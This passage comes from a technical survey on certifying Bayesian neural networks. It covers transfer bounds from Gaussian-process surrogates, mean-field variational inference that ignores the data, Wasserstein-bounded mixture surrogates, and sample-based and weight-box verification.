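A simpler argument shows where such a factor comes from. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the priors of the network and the GP over the outputs at the training and test inputs, with average likelihoods $Z_P$ and $Z$. The GP's average $Z$ is its marginal likelihood, the $p(D)$ in Bayes' rule. For any event $A$, such as a drop of more than $\delta$ at one of the test inputs, the two posterior probabilities differ by

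$$P(A \mid D) - Q(A \mid D) = \frac{1}{Z}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_P[1_A \ell] - \mathbb{E}_Q[1_A \ell]\big) + P(A \mid D)\,(Z - Z_P)\Big],$$

where $1_A$ is 1 if $A$ happens and 0 otherwise. Both differences on the right compare the average of a quantity between 0 and $\ell_{\max}$ under the two priors. Neither can exceed $\ell_{\max}$ times the total variation distance, which gives

$$\mathrm{TV}(\text{posteriors}) \le \frac{2\,\ell_{\max}}{Z}\;\mathrm{TV}(\text{priors}).$$

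The acceptance rate at 1,000 units in Hron and colleagues' experiment suggests that $Z$ is about 0.43% of $\ell_{\max}$, so the factor is about 465. For a ReLU network with 512 units, the distance between the priors at one input was 0.0017. Multiplying that distance by 465 would give a bound of 0.79, which is useless for a certificate.

The factor grows exponentially with the number of data points. If each of 100 points halves $Z$ relative to $\ell_{\max}$, then $\ell_{\max}/Z = 2^{100}$ and the factor is $2^{101}$, or about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$. Even if the distance between the priors were $0.9/N$, as in the ReLU example with one input, the network would need more than $10^{32}$ units to reduce the posterior bound to 0.01.

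Halving is a realistic rate. With Gaussian noise, a new target exactly at the GP's predicted mean halves the ratio if the GP's variance there is three times the noise variance. More data reduce the GP's variance, but the ratio keeps falling. Even if the GP predicted the true function exactly, with zero variance, the targets would typically differ from it by one standard deviation of the noise, and each would multiply the ratio by about $e^{-1/2} \approx 0.61$. After 100 points, the factor would still be about $10^{22}$.

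A small difference between priors can become a large difference between posteriors. Suppose that the network's prior equals the GP's in 99.9% of draws, and that in the other 0.1% the network fits the data perfectly but fails somewhere in $T$. Suppose also that the GP's functions never fail, and that a perfect fit has 1,000 times the GP's average likelihood. The rare functions then have about half of the posterior probability, so the failure probability is about 50% for the network and zero for the GP.

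Hron and colleagues' experiment gives no sign of anything so extreme, and the true distance between posteriors may usually be far below the bound. Proving that would require knowing how the two priors differ among the functions that fit the data, and the total variation distance between the priors doesn't provide this information.

### Variational inference can ignore the data

In practice, a BNN usually samples from an approximate posterior $q$, which need not approach the GP posterior. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, studied mean-field variational inference, a common method in which $q$ gives every weight its own independent Gaussian. They assumed Gaussian noise of constant variance and a Lipschitz nonlinearity that is odd ($\phi(-z) = -\phi(z)$), such as tanh. They proved that, for any fixed dataset and any depth, the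 outputs under the best mean-field $q$ converge to the GP prior at any finite set of inputs as the width grows. A version of the theorem for networks with an output bias also covers the sigmoid, though the bias can still learn an overall constant.

The cause is a conflict between fitting the data and staying near the prior. Variational inference maximises the average log-likelihood under $q$ minus $\mathrm{KL}(q,p)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $q$ from the prior. Take one hidden layer of $N$ tanh units with standard Gaussian priors on the weights, and divide the output by $\sqrt N$ instead of shrinking the weight variances. The average output can then move away from zero only at a large cost:

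1. Under $q$ the weights are independent, so the average of each term $v_j h_j(x)$ is the average output weight times the average hidden value.
2. If the weights into a hidden unit have mean zero, its positive and negative values cancel and its average is zero. To move the output, $q$ must therefore shift the means of the output weights *and* those of the hidden weights.
3. Let $A$ be the root of the sum of squared means of the output weights, and $B$ the same for the hidden weights and biases. The divergence from the prior is at least $(A^2+B^2)/2$, which is at least $AB$.

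For an input with $d$ components, this gives

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_q[f(x)]\big| \le \frac{AB}{\sqrt N}\sqrt{1+\frac{\|x\|^2}{d}} \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q,p)}{\sqrt N}\sqrt{1+\frac{\|x\|^2}{d}}.$$

A wider network therefore needs a larger divergence to reach the same average output. But the best $q$ can have only a limited divergence, because it has to score at least as well as the prior, whose divergence is zero. Suppose there are two targets, $+1$ and $-1$, with noise variance 0.1. The output of a tanh network has variance at most 1 under the prior, so a perfect fit would improve the average log-likelihood by at most 20. The best $q$ then has a divergence of at most 20 at any width. For an input with $\|x\|^2 = d$, the average output is at most 0.28 with 10,000 units and 0.03 with a million, so neither network can come close to its targets.

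The exact posterior avoids this conflict because its weights depend on one another. In the two-weight network with one observation near 1, the posterior had one ridge where both weights were positive and another where both were negative. Each weight averages to zero over the two ridges, yet their product averages to about 1. Independent weights cannot produce this, since the average of their product is the product of their averages.

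Coker and colleagues trained ten tanh-like networks at each width on two observations with targets $-1$ and $+1$. Above about 1,000 units, the average prediction stayed within roughly 0.01 of the prior mean, far closer than the theoretical bound required, but the GP posterior fitted both points. The test error of tanh networks also increased with width on several synthetic datasets and two real datasets about concrete.

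Networks with ReLU units behave less predictably. ReLU values are never negative, so their average under the prior is positive and depends on the input. Giving every output weight a mean of $1/\sqrt N$ therefore produces a non-constant prediction, with a total divergence from the prior of only $\tfrac12$ at any width. Coker and colleagues used this to build a dataset on which the best mean-field ReLU network does not revert to the prior. On their two-point dataset, however, a ReLU network with about four million units still looked much like the prior. On other datasets, wider networks were sometimes closer to the prior than narrower ones and sometimes further away.

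Some mean-field BNNs in use may still have learned from their data. The theorem is about the best $q$ in the limit, and Coker and colleagues say that their finite-width bounds are generally too loose for the widths people commonly train. Their bounds show that the mean and variance return to the prior as the dataset also grows only when the width is much larger than $n^{L+1}$, where $n$ is the number of data points and $L$ the number of hidden layers. For 100 points, $n^{L+1}$ is 10,000 with one hidden layer and 100 million with three. Many users also reduce the weight of the divergence in the objective, which lets the network fit the data more closely. Coker and colleagues suggest that this may compensate for the problem they found.

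Where the theorem applies, however, extra width makes a GP posterior certificate less relevant to the network. For the GP with one training point at $x = 0$, the posterior at $x = 1$ had mean 0.55 and variance 0.67, while the prior had mean 0 and variance 1, so the $W_2$ distance between them is 0.58. If a wide network returned to that prior, its distance from the GP posterior at this input would approach 0.58 as we added units. At $\delta = 0.5$, the transfer inequality is informative only if the distance is below 0.25.

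One could instead compare such a network with its own prior. The total variation distance between the two random functions, over the whole of $T$, is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(q,p)/2}$, and the divergence has a closed form for independent Gaussian weights. For this bound to guarantee an error of at most 0.01, the divergence must be at most 0.0002. A network that close to its prior has learned almost nothing, so the guarantee would have little practical value.

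### Gradient descent leads to a different Gaussian process

Ordinary training produces a single set of weights rather than a distribution over them, but it starts from random weights. If we train many copies of a network from different starting weights, their predictions at a given input form a distribution. *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan, 2025) bounds the distance between that distribution and a GP at any training time $t$, which is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps. The bound applies to networks with one hidden layer and Gaussian starting weights, trained by continuous-time gradient descent on the squared error with no penalty on the weights.

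The GP comes from linearising the network around its *starting* weights, whereas the Laplace method linearises around the trained ones. In a wide network, each weight moves so little during this kind of training that the linearisation remains accurate. Let $k(x,x') = J(x)J(x')^\top$ be the neural tangent kernel at the start, and suppose there is one training point $x$ with target $y$. The error of the linearised network at $x$ shrinks at the rate $k(x,x)$, so after time $t$ the output at another input $x'$ is

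$$f_t(x') = f_0(x') + \frac{k(x',x)}{k(x,x)}\big(1-e^{-k(x,x)\,t}\big)\big(y - f_0(x)\big).$$

As the width grows, $k$ approaches a fixed kernel $k_\infty$ and the initial function $f_0$ approaches a GP. The trained function is then a linear combination of Gaussian values plus a constant, so it is also a GP.

This GP generally differs from the Bayesian posterior, because $k_\infty$ includes the effect of training the hidden weights and the prior kernel does not. For the wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, a noiseless observation of 1 at $(1,0)$ gave a Bayesian prediction at $(0,1)$ with mean 0.318 and variance 0.899. For these inputs, $k_\infty(x',x)/k_\infty(x,x)$ is half the prior correlation, so the predictions of networks trained to convergence have mean 0.159 and variance 0.924 at $(0,1)$. In Hron and colleagues' experiment, too, the predictions of wide BNNs matched the Bayesian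 GP and clearly differed from those based on the neural tangent kernel.

The one exception is when we train only the output weights. The two kernels are then equal, and training to convergence gives the Bayesian posterior for noise-free data. Otherwise, a certificate for the gradient-descent GP can at best transfer to a network trained from a random start, or to an ensemble of such networks, but not to a BNN.

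For a network with $N$ hidden units and $d$ inputs, the theorem of Mosig García and colleagues reads

$$W_2^2 \le r\left(\frac{a_1 \log N}{\lambda^3 N d} + \frac{a_2\, d\,(1+t^8)}{\lambda^r N^{r/4}}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $k_\infty$ on the training inputs, $r \ge 5$ is a number that the user chooses, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are constants independent of $N$, $d$ and $t$. At a fixed training time, $W_2$ therefore shrinks like $\sqrt{\log N / N}$. The corresponding rate before training is $1/N$, so Mosig García and colleagues think that a better bound may be possible.

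The factor $t^8$ comes from rare starting weights for which the kernel at the start is far from $k_\infty$. The paper leaves open whether the true error can grow this fast. A larger $r$ makes the second term shrink faster as the width $N$ grows, but also raises $1/\lambda$ to a higher power. Together these give $(\lambda N^{1/4})^{-r}$, so increasing $r$ helps only if $N$ exceeds $1/\lambda^4$, which is 10,000 when $\lambda = 0.1$.

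For long training times, the printed theorem also seems to omit a term. The proof adds the distance from the network to its linearisation and the distance from the linearisation to the GP. A separate proposition bounds the square of the second distance by a constant times $(1+t^2)/N$, but the theorem does not include this term. With it included, the bound goes to zero only if $t$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt N$, whereas Mosig García and colleagues claim convergence for training times that grow like any power of $N$.

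The nonlinearity and its slope must be bounded and Lipschitz, which excludes ReLU, although Mosig García and colleagues expect the result to hold for ReLU too. $\lambda$ must be positive, which is a mild condition for non-polynomial units. The width must also satisfy an inequality that depends on the data. For tanh units and one training point with $\|x\|^2 = d$ and target 1, the inequality requires about 12,000 units. For 100 mutually orthogonal inputs of the same length and targets of $\pm1$, it requires about two billion. The proof needs this width, but real networks may approach the GP at much smaller widths.

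The paper's experiments used 10,000 sigmoid networks at each of several widths from 2 to 256, each trained on a single point for 100 steps. The estimated $W_2$ distance from the GP fell roughly as a power law in width. The paper also plots 100 networks at each of two larger widths, 700 and 1,000, trained on two points, against the GP's mean and 95% band. These tests support the predicted trend for very small datasets but do not give the constants $a_1$ and $a_2$. The theorem also covers only one test input at a time, and its constants depend on that input, so it gives no bound over $T$.

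In 2023, Trevisan bounded the error of GP approximations for exact posteriors. Adams and colleagues, whose paper first appeared as a preprint in July 2024, are therefore too broad in describing earlier GP approximations with guarantees as limited to untrained networks. In 2025, Celli and Peccati extended Trevisan's result, and Mosig García and colleagues covered networks trained by gradient descent. However, none of these theorems gives a numerical error for a particular trained network or applies to the approximate posterior $q$ of a deployed BNN. Adams and colleagues get such a number by starting from the distribution over the weights that training returned, whether or not it is close to the exact posterior.

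## Can a surrogate be built with a proved error bound?

A surrogate with a proved error bound can be built for a finite set of inputs. Adams and colleagues propagate the trained weight distribution through the network layer by layer and track every error they introduce. This produces a mixture of several Gaussians as the surrogate, with an upper bound on its $W_2$ distance from the network. The bound is usually far larger than the distance estimated by sampling.

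### Why one Gaussian may not be enough

Suppose that dropout leaves a network's output at either $+1$ or $-1$, with equal probability. The closest Gaussian in $W_2$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.798, and it is 0.60 away from the output distribution. More computation cannot reduce this error if the surrogate is a single Gaussian. An equal mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviation 0.01, one centred on each value, is 0.01 away, and making the two Gaussians narrower reduces the distance further.

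A mixture of enough Gaussians can approximate any output distribution with finite variance as closely as we like, so Adams and colleagues allow any finite number of them. They note that the method could be restricted to a single Gaussian, but the error might then never become arbitrarily small.

A mixture also suits a BNN because, with Gaussian output weights, the network's output distribution is already a mixture of Gaussians, with one component for every possible setting of the hidden values. The method keeps a finite number of these infinitely many settings.

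Certifying a mixture surrogate takes little extra work. The inequality that transfers a certificate to the network holds for any surrogate, Gaussian or not, and a mixture's failure probability is the weighted average of its components' failure probabilities. If a component with weight 0.9 fails with probability 0.001 and one with weight 0.1 fails with probability 0.05, the mixture fails with probability 0.0059.

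### One pass through the network

For a given input and Gaussian weights, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Multiply the input by the random weights of the first layer and add the biases (an affine layer). The result is exactly Gaussian.
2. If the current distribution is a mixture with too many components, compress it by merging similar ones.
3. Discretise each Gaussian, which means replacing it with a finite set of points that each have their own probability.
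4. Apply the nonlinearity, such as ReLU or tanh, to every point.
5. Multiply by the weights of the next layer. Each point is now a known vector of hidden values, so the result is one Gaussian per point, and together these form a new mixture. Return to the compression step, or stop at the output.

Only compression and discretisation introduce new errors, because the other steps are exact.

For example, in the one-weight tanh network at $x = 2$, the value before the tanh is Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. We now also multiply the tanh by an output weight $v$ with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. Discretising the Gaussian into two equally likely points gives 1.20 and 2.80, whose tanh values are 0.834 and 0.993. Multiplying by $v$ gives an equal mixture of two Gaussians, with means 0.834 and 0.993 and standard deviations 0.083 and 0.099.

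This surrogate almost never gives a negative output, while the network does so in 2.3% of draws. The method proves only that the $W_2$ distance is at most 0.61, a bound large enough to warn clearly that the surrogate may be inaccurate. With ten points instead of two, the lowest point is below zero and has probability 2.5%, so the surrogate's probability of a negative output is close to the true one. Linearising the network gave a probability below $10^{-40}$.

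With ten points, the proved distance between the surrogate and the network is 0.15. Together with the surrogate's probabilities, this distance implies that the network's output is negative in at most about 16% of draws. With 100 points, the proved limit falls to about 4%.

### Turning a Gaussian into points

The simplest discretisation replaces a standard Gaussian with two points. By symmetry, one point should stand for all positive draws and the other for all negative ones. The best place for the first is the average positive draw, $\sqrt{2/\pi} = 0.798$, and the best place for the second is $-0.798$. The mean squared distance moved is then

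$$W_2^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[(|Z| - 0.798)^2\big] = 1 - \frac{2}{\pi} = 0.363,$$

where $Z$ is the standard Gaussian, so $W_2$ is 0.60.

This is the exact distance, because every draw has to end at one of the two points and cannot do better than the nearer one. The same holds for any set of points. Send each draw to the nearest point, give each point the probability of all the draws it receives, and the mean squared distance moved is the exact $W_2^2$. For a Gaussian on the line, it has a closed form. With the best placement, the errors are:

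| Points | $W_2^2$ | $W_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.363 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.190 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.080 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.023 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.0003 | 0.016 |

Ten times as many points reduce the distance by a factor of roughly ten.

A hidden layer with $n$ neurons requires points in $n$ dimensions. Adams and colleagues rotate the coordinates to the principal directions of the Gaussian, along which its components are independent, and place a grid in those coordinates. If the variance along direction $j$ is $\lambda_j$ and the grid has $N_j$ points along it, then

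$$W_2^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \lambda_j\, e(N_j),$$

where $e(N)$ is the squared error for a standard Gaussian with $N$ points. A direction with only one point contributes its whole variance, since $e(1) = 1$.

Using two points in each of 128 directions would take $2^{128}$ points, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, so the algorithm has to choose which directions get more than one. Suppose the variance is 1 along one direction, 0.1 along another and 0.001 along each of the remaining 126. The best grid of ten points has five along the first direction and two along the second. Its squared error is $0.080 + 0.036 + 0.126 = 0.242$, which gives a distance of 0.49. More than half of the squared error comes from the 126 directions with one point each. Giving one of them a second point would double the size of the grid but lower the squared error by only 0.0006.

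In the worst case, the number of points therefore grows exponentially with the layer's width. Adams and colleagues report that most of the variance usually lies in a few neurons, so small grids can still work well.

Without compression, the mixture would also grow with depth. With ten points per component, three hidden layers would give 1,000 output components and five would give 100,000. The compression step groups components with nearby means and replaces each group with one Gaussian that has the group's mean and covariance. To bound the error this introduces, the program matches old components with new ones so that the overall distance is as small as possible, using the known $W_2$ distance between two Gaussians for each match. A less restricted way of moving the probability might give a smaller distance, so the result is an upper bound on $W_2$.

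Separate grids for each component waste points when components overlap. If two standard Gaussians nearly coincide, giving each its own five points puts ten points at about five positions, with an error of 0.28. One shared grid of ten points would reduce the error to 0.15. *discretize_distributions* (Adams, Alwash and Laurenti, 2025) describes a Python package that groups components around the peaks of the mixture and uses a shared grid where their principal directions agree. Sharing a grid makes discretisation more efficient, but the proved distance also depends on how much the later layers magnify each error.

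### How errors grow with depth

Let $S_k$ be the discretisation error at hidden layer $k$ and $C_k$ the compression error there. The main theorem of Adams and colleagues (Theorem 17) combines them for a network with $K$ hidden layers:

$$\hat W_1 = 0, \qquad \hat W_{k+1} = L_k\,\big(\hat W_k + C_k + S_k\big), \qquad L_k = L_\sigma \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|W_k\|^2}.$$

Here $L_\sigma$ is the steepest slope of the nonlinearity, $W_k$ is the random weight matrix after hidden layer $k$, and $\|W_k\|$ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The final value $\hat W_{K+1}$ is an upper bound on the $W_2$ distance between the network's output and the mixture.

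The proof tracks the distance between two hidden vectors, one from the network and one from the surrogate. Before each nonlinearity, the new errors increase this distance by at most their total size, by the triangle inequality. The nonlinearity then multiplies the distance by at most $L_\sigma$, and the weights multiply it by at most $\|W_k\|$.

The bound therefore multiplies an error made in an early layer by the constants of all later layers. If every $L_k$ is 3 and every layer adds an error of 0.1, the bound is 0.3 with one hidden layer, 1.2 with two and 3.9 with three.

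Adding points and components can make $S_k$ and $C_k$ as small as desired. So for any finite set of inputs and any $\epsilon > 0$, some finite mixture has a proved distance of at most $\epsilon$ (Theorem 21). With several inputs, the algorithm discretises their hidden values jointly. Inputs with highly correlated values add little error, but the bound grows linearly with the number of inputs if the values are nearly uncorrelated.

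Adams and colleagues illustrate the calculation with two hidden layers of one neuron each, $L_1 = 0.5$, $L_2 = 0.41$ and a target of 0.2. They allow each layer half of the total, so the first discretisation may have an error of up to $0.1/(0.5 \times 0.41) = 0.49$. To choose the number of points $N$, they use an explicit bound for an evenly spaced grid (Proposition 13). For a standard Gaussian and $N \ge 2$, it is

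$$W_2^2 \le \frac{4\ln N}{N^2} + \frac{4}{N^2\sqrt{2\pi}}\Big(\sqrt{\ln N} + \frac{1}{4\sqrt{\ln N}}\Big).$$

The first Gaussian has variance 0.8 and needs six points to satisfy the condition, although the paper states that five are enough. The formula gives a squared error of 0.281 for five points and 0.213 for six, and the limit is 0.238. The second layer has three components, and the printed grids of three, four and three points give 0.20, four times the limit of 0.050. Nine points per component would satisfy the formula.

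The example still meets its target because the formula greatly overestimates the error of small grids. The exact errors of the printed grids are about 0.27 at the first layer and 0.24 at the second. With the stated compression error of 0.02, the recursion gives $0.41 \times (0.5 \times 0.27 + 0.02 + 0.24) \approx 0.16$, which is below the target of 0.2.

In larger networks, the constants $L_k$ can loosen the error bound far more than a poor grid does. The average of $\|W_k\|^2$ is hard to compute, so Adams and colleagues replace its square root with an upper bound: the norm of the mean matrix plus the square root of the summed weight variances. For a 128-by-128 matrix of independent weights with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, this bound is 12.8, although the matrix's norm is typically only about 2.3. Even 2.3 overstates the usual stretch, because it applies to the direction that the matrix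 stretches most. A vector chosen independently of the weights becomes only about 1.13 times longer. Over two such layers, the bound multiplies the error by 164, while a realistic factor would be 1.3.

Part of this looseness looks avoidable. The weights of each layer are independent of the hidden vectors that enter it, so the mean squared distance after the layer depends on the weights only through the matrix $\mathbb{E}[W_k^\top W_k]$. The proof would therefore work with the square root of this matrix's largest eigenvalue in place of $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|W_k\|^2}$, which lowers the factor in the example from 12.8 to 1.13. Adams and colleagues mention a different improvement that takes more computation. It uses the slope of the nonlinearity near each point instead of its steepest slope anywhere.

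### Measured error and proved bound

Adams and colleagues tested the method on networks trained by variational inference and by dropout. They compared each proved bound with an estimate of the distance between the network and the mixture, based on 1,000 samples of each. For CIFAR-10, they put the random layers after VGG-2, a small convolutional network that had fixed weights in some tests and dropout in another.

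They report relative distances, meaning $W_2$ divided by the root-mean-square size of the surrogate's output. The table gives averages over 100 test images, with a separate surrogate for each image:

| Data and network | Measured | Proved bound | Bound ÷ measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, one hidden layer of 128, variational | 0.00058 | 0.053 | 90 |
| Digits, two hidden layers of 128, variational | 0.00127 | 0.449 | 350 |
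| Clothing, one hidden layer of 128, variational | 0.00017 | 0.070 | 410 |
| Clothing, two hidden layers of 128, variational | 0.028 | 1.45 | 50 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-2 and one hidden layer of 128, variational | 0.006 | 0.577 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-2 and two hidden layers of 128, variational | 0.049 | 2.36 | 50 |
| Digits, one hidden layer of 64, dropout | 0.275 | 0.944 | 3 |
| Digits, two hidden layers of 64, dropout | 0.419 | 1.38 | 3 |
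| CIFAR-10, VGG-2 with dropout and one variational layer of 32 | 0.275 | 180 | 650 |

A relative bound above 1 does not rule out even a network whose output is always zero. Matching such a network means moving every draw of the surrogate to zero, so the distance between them is exactly the root-mean-square size of the surrogate's output, which is a relative distance of 1. Six of the fifteen networks in the paper have bounds above 1, including five of the seven with two fully connected hidden layers.

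The smaller bounds are also hard to use for certificates about single draws. With a relative bound of 0.053, keeping the distance term of the transfer inequality below 1% requires a $\delta$ more than 20 times the bound, so the certificate could only rule out drops larger than the typical size of the whole output. The same bound is more informative for a system that averages over the posterior, because it limits the difference between the network's average output and the surrogate's to about 5% of the output's typical size.

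For the variational networks, all but three of the measured relative distances are below 0.01, although the paper claims that all of them are. The exceptions are 0.011, 0.028 and 0.049. But a small relative distance does not prove that the surrogate has the right spread. If an output has mean 10 and standard deviation 0.1, replacing it with the constant 10 removes all the uncertainty, yet the relative distance is only 0.01.

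This may matter for the reported results. On Kin8nm, a regression dataset about a robot arm, a network with one hidden layer had a measured distance of 0.00012 and a proved bound of 0.042. Even two independent samples of 1,000 draws from the same one-dimensional Gaussian are typically about 0.06 standard deviations apart. So if the samples used to measure the distance were independent, the network's standard deviation was probably at most about 0.002 of its output's typical size. The proved bound would then be at least 20 standard deviations, far too large to check the network's uncertainty.

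Dropout networks had larger measured errors because their outputs have many separate peaks. A layer of 64 units has $2^{64}$ ways to switch units on or off, so a small mixture leaves out most of this structure. Raising the compression size from 10 to 10,000 components lowered the proved bound for the smaller digit network from 0.944 to 0.357. For the CIFAR-10 network with dropout, the bound fell only from 180 to 145.

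For variational networks, merging each hidden mixture into a single Gaussian barely changed the proved bound in most cases. With two hidden layers on digits, the bound was 0.450 with merging and 0.449 without any compression. Adams and colleagues conclude that single Gaussians approximate these networks well. They may be right, but the bound could also barely change because another error dominates it. Even with merging, the final output is still a mixture, because the last layer produces one Gaussian for each point.

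Adams and colleagues also found that the proved bound fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of discretisation points, for grids of up to about 10,000 points. The number of points required for the results in the table is unclear, because several of the same figures appear in another of the paper's tables with a stated size of 100 instead of 10.

The computation usually took tenths of a second per test point on a laptop processor. Estimating means and covariances from 10,000 sampled networks generally took about 100 times as long. Placing the points in a cross along the principal directions instead of on a grid reduced the measured error from 0.419 to 0.086 for the larger dropout network on digits. The cross has no computable error bound, so it is an option only for users who do not need a proof.

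### Fitting the network to the Gaussian process

The same calculation can bring a network closer to a Gaussian process that somebody has already chosen. The triangle inequality gives

$$W_2(\text{network, GP}) \le \hat W_2(\text{network, mixture}) + W_2(\text{mixture, GP}),$$

and Adams and colleagues can compute an upper bound on each term. Both bounds have gradients with respect to the means and variances of the weights, so an optimiser can adjust the weight distribution to reduce them.

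They used this to choose priors. For tanh networks with two hidden layers, they tuned the variance of every weight so that the untrained network resembled a GP with a squared-exponential kernel. The tuning objective weighted the network-to-mixture bound at only 0.01 and the mixture-to-GP distance at 0.99. With 64 units per layer and a kernel length scale of 1, tuning lowered the measured relative distance at 20 inputs from 0.97 to 0.25. With a length scale of 0.5, which gives faster-varying functions, it fell from 1.23 to 0.47. An earlier method by Tran and colleagues reached 0.30 and 0.53 respectively.

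On several small regression datasets, networks with tuned priors also predicted better after training than networks with the default prior, so the method is useful for designing a BNN. It would not be enough to transfer a certificate, because a measured distance of 0.25 is still large and training changes the distribution again.

### Which networks and inputs the bound covers

The recursion requires the weights of different layers to be independent. Weights within a layer may depend on one another, so the method covers mean-field variational inference, dropout, and Laplace approximations with a separate covariance block for each layer. If the weight distribution is not Gaussian, the algorithm can discretise the weights as well. Adams and colleagues write that their approach generalises to any approximate inference technique, but this holds only if the technique returns a weight distribution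 that is independent across layers.

The two-weight network trained on one point shows the error that comes from ignoring covariance between weights. Its Laplace approximation had mean 1 for both weights and a covariance of $-0.48$ between them, so the average output at $x = 1$ was $1 - 0.48 = 0.52$. Ignoring the covariance in order to use the algorithm would give an average output of 1. The resulting error bound would be valid for a network with independent weights, but not for this one.

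Exact posteriors generally have dependent layers too, so the method does not apply to them. It measures only how far the surrogate is from the network under the approximate posterior $q$, which is the right comparison for a deployed system that samples from $q$.

*Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance* (Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues, 2025) extends the discretisation to any function with a bounded slope on each of finitely many pieces. The error bound also holds when the starting distribution is known only to lie within a chosen Wasserstein distance of a nominal one. One could try to avoid the need for independence between layers by treating the joint distribution of all the weights as the starting distribution and the network's output at a fixed input as the function.

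However, the slope of even the product $w_2 w_1$ grows without limit as the weights grow, so the result does not directly cover a BNN with Gaussian weights in several layers. Figueiredo and colleagues also tested only up to ten dimensions, whereas even a small network has thousands of weights. Their method is better suited to systems that apply the same function repeatedly, such as a simulated car that updates its position at every time step. For these systems, they prove that the error bound settles at a fixed value under conditions on the function. For example, if each step adds an error of 0.1 and then halves the total, the bound never exceeds 0.1.

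The bound of Adams and colleagues holds only at a finite set of inputs chosen in advance, which is its most important limitation for adversarial robustness. They note that robustness may require approximations valid over whole regions, and leave this to future research.

With one or two input dimensions, a limit on the network's slope could probably extend a bound proved on a grid to all of $T$. Because the layers are independent, the root mean square of the network's steepest slope is at most the product of its layer constants, including one for the first layer. The error over all of $T$ would then be at most this product times the largest distance from any point of $T$ to the grid, plus the proved distance on the grid.

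For images, the grid is far too large, and the algorithm would have to discretise the hidden values at all of its points together.

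## How can the network be certified without a surrogate?

A BNN with fixed weights is an ordinary neural network, and programs called verifiers can prove limits on its output for every input in $T$. Several methods build on these verifiers to certify the BNN directly, so they don't need a bound on the distance $W$ to a Gaussian process.

Sampling and weight boxes bound the probability that a single network drawn from the posterior is safe throughout $T$. Dual optimisation and dynamic programming bound the averaged prediction. All four methods certify either the approximate posterior $q$ or a finite set of networks sampled from a posterior, and none measures how far either is from the exact posterior.

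### Verifying one sampled network at a time

In 2019, Cardelli and colleagues proposed drawing a weight setting from the posterior, verifying the resulting network over all of $T$, and repeating this many times. Each draw either fails somewhere in $T$ or does not. Let $p$ be the true failure probability and $\hat p$ the share of $n$ verified networks that fail. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

$$P\big(|\hat p - p| > \theta\big) \le 2e^{-2n\theta^2}.$$

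With 1,060 draws and $\theta = 0.05$, the right-hand side is 0.01, so the estimate is within 0.05 of the true value with 99% confidence. The number of draws needed does not depend on the number of weights, layers or pixels.

Comparing samples of the network and a surrogate at chosen inputs gives no such guarantee, because it can miss a narrow spike like the one constructed earlier. A verifier covers all of $T$, so it would find the spike in every draw that has one.

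Higher confidence takes relatively few extra draws. With the same $\theta$, reducing the chance of a wrong answer from 1% to one in a billion raises the number of draws from 1,060 to about 4,300. Certifying that failures are rare takes far more draws. If all 1,060 networks pass, we can conclude with 99% confidence only that the failure probability is below 0.43%. Certifying a failure probability below one in a million at the same confidence would take about 4.6 million networks, all of which pass.

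Cardelli and colleagues used $\theta = 0.075$ and allowed a 7.5% chance of a wrong answer, so they needed at most 292 draws. Their algorithm stops earlier when the estimate is close to 0 or 1, where sampling noise is smaller. For example, it needs at most 171 draws once a confidence interval for the probability lies entirely below 0.1. The check took 120 seconds per image on average.

Verification is the main constraint because deciding whether an ordinary network is safe over a region is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. A fast verifier may therefore be unable to determine whether some draws are safe. Counting those draws as failures keeps an upper bound on $p$ valid but makes it looser. The experiments with full verification used networks with one hidden layer of 512 units to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, and the perturbations covered only a marked patch of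 each of two images.

Cardelli and colleagues also tested a traffic-sign convolutional network with about 4.3 million weights. They attacked each sampled network instead of verifying it. Attacks can miss failures, so the share of successful attacks may be well below the true failure probability.

The results on digits depended strongly on the method used to approximate the posterior. With dropout, the estimated probability of safety jumped from 1 to 0 as the perturbation grew, as if nearly all the drawn networks failed at the same point. With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, the probability changed gradually. The networks had similar accuracy, so accuracy alone would not have shown this difference.

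A bound on individual drawn networks can also certify the decision made by averaging them. Suppose at least 95% of drawn networks give the correct class a probability above 0.6 everywhere in $T$. Probabilities are never negative, so the average stays above $0.95 \times 0.6 = 0.57$ and the predicted class cannot change. Wicker and colleagues state this inequality for network outputs in general, but it can fail when outputs may be negative, because a few large negative draws can pull the average down.

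### Boxes of safe weights

A bound from sampling always has some chance of being wrong. To avoid this, Wicker and colleagues check whole boxes of weight settings. If every setting in a box is safe for every input in $T$, a network drawn from $q$ is safe with at least the probability of the box under $q$. We can add the probabilities of several safe boxes if the boxes do not overlap.

For example, let the network be $f(x) = wx$ with inputs in $T = [0.9, 1.1]$, let $w$ be Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, and call an output safe if it exceeds 0.5. For $w$ in the box $[0.8, 1.2]$, the lowest possible output is $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$, so every output is safe. The box contains 95.4% of the probability, so the network is safe on all of $T$ with probability at least 0.954. The true probability is above 0.9999, because the network is safe whenever $w$ exceeds 0.556.

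A wider box can give a better bound. The box $[0.56, 1.44]$ is also safe and gives a bound of 0.99999. But $[0.5, 1.5]$ fails the check because its lowest output is 0.45, so it adds nothing to the bound, even though almost all of its probability is on safe weights.

For a larger network, the program computes an interval for every unit, layer by layer, a technique called interval bound propagation. With a second weight that has the same distribution, the network becomes $f(x) = w_2 w_1 x$. If both weights lie in $[0.8, 1.2]$, the hidden value is between 0.72 and 1.32, and the output is between 0.576 and 1.584. This box of weights is safe, but its probability is $0.954^2 \approx 0.911$, while the true safety probability is about 0.9998.

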